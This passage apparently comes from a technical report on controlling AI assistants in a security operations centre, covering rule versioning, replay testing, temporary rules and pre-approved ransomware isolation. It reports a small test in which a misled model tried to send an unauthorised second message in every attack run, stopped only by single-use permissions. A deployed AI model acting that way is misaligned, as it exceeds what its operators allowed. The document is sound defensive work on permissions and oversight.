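Rules need maintenance because tools, suppliers and servers change. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Tiffany and colleagues measure this work. For example, if a SOC has 60 rules, changes each one twice a year, and spends two hours on each change, including review and testing, maintenance takes 240 hours a year, or nearly five hours a week.

Model-written rules can reduce this work, but the organisation still needs permanent rules. In Progent, these take priority, and the rules for a task can't allow anything the permanent rules forbid. But a call that the permanent rules explicitly allow isn't checked against the task's rules, so the permanent rules should explicitly allow only harmless operations.

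If a SOC manages its rules like code, as Addington advises for Agent-Lock, each version needs a number, an author, a reviewer and a reason for the change. In *PACE* (2026), the version also advances when someone changes a tool's description, a permission or the code that connects a tool, since any of these can alter a decision. Requests already waiting for approval should be checked against the new version before they run.

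Before releasing a version, the SOC can replay past incidents:

1. Take the tool calls from earlier cases, with the facts on record at the time of each call.
2. Run the old and new rules on them.
3. List every call whose verdict has changed.
4. Have an analyst decide whether each change is intended.

A replay that tests new rules needs the facts as they stood at the time. If SRV-7 was an ordinary server last month and is now a domain controller, a replay with today's register could produce a refusal that is wrongly blamed on the new rules. Palumbo and colleagues replayed 998 recorded checks against the final record of events to measure speed, but a test of verdicts needs the record as it stood at each step.

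Replay covers only what assistants have already tried. A new refusal would also have changed what the assistant did next, which the recording can't show. The SOC should therefore add hostile requests of its own and run some cases live against decoy machines.

Emergencies require quicker changes. During an incident, a SOC might let the assistant send reports to an outside response firm for 48 hours, with the end time written into the rule so that nobody has to remember to remove it. Expiry is less safe for a temporary ban, because the assistant regains access when the ban lapses. The person responsible should get a warning before a ban ends and decide whether to renew it.

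### Approving containment in advance

Delay is most dangerous with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so attackers can demand payment, because it can spread while a request waits for approval. If the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes, one infected machine becomes eight during a 30-minute wait.

A SOC can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a mistake. Suppose a wrongly isolated workstation costs one hour of one person's work. Waiting on a real infection lets it reach three more machines, each of which takes eight hours to rebuild. If *p* is the probability that the workstation is infected, immediate isolation has the lower expected cost when:

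24*p* > 1 − *p*

This holds whenever *p* is above 4%. If wrongly isolating the domain controller DC-01 makes 500 people lose an hour each, the right side becomes 500(1 − *p*) and the threshold rises to about 95%. A compromised domain controller could do far more damage than a workstation, which would lower the threshold, but a person still needs to make the decision.

The SOC could therefore approve a few reversible steps in advance. For workstation isolation, the standing approval might set these conditions:

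- The asset register lists the machine as an ordinary workstation.
- The EDR platform's own records show rapid encryption of files on it.
- An analyst receives an alert at the first isolation, and each machine reconnects after an hour unless someone confirms that it should stay offline.
- A named manager owns the approval and must renew it every three months.

Each isolation should use a new permission that covers one machine and then expires. *CreepScope* (2026) compared such permissions with longer-lasting ones in a very small test. A misled model tried to send an unauthorised second message in all 12 attack runs. The longer-lasting permissions allowed it in all nine of their runs, and the single-step permission blocked it in all three of its runs.

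Limits on disruptive actions need an exception for outbreaks. A limit of two isolations an hour would leave the third infected machine connected. The SOC could set a higher limit for machines on which the EDR platform itself has recorded encryption, and keep the low limit for everything else.

If software can check every condition, a conventional playbook could isolate the machine without a language model. The assistant is more useful for finding related machines, such as those that ran the same program but have not started encrypting files. Those machines do not meet the conditions, so an analyst would have to approve isolating them, ideally as one group.
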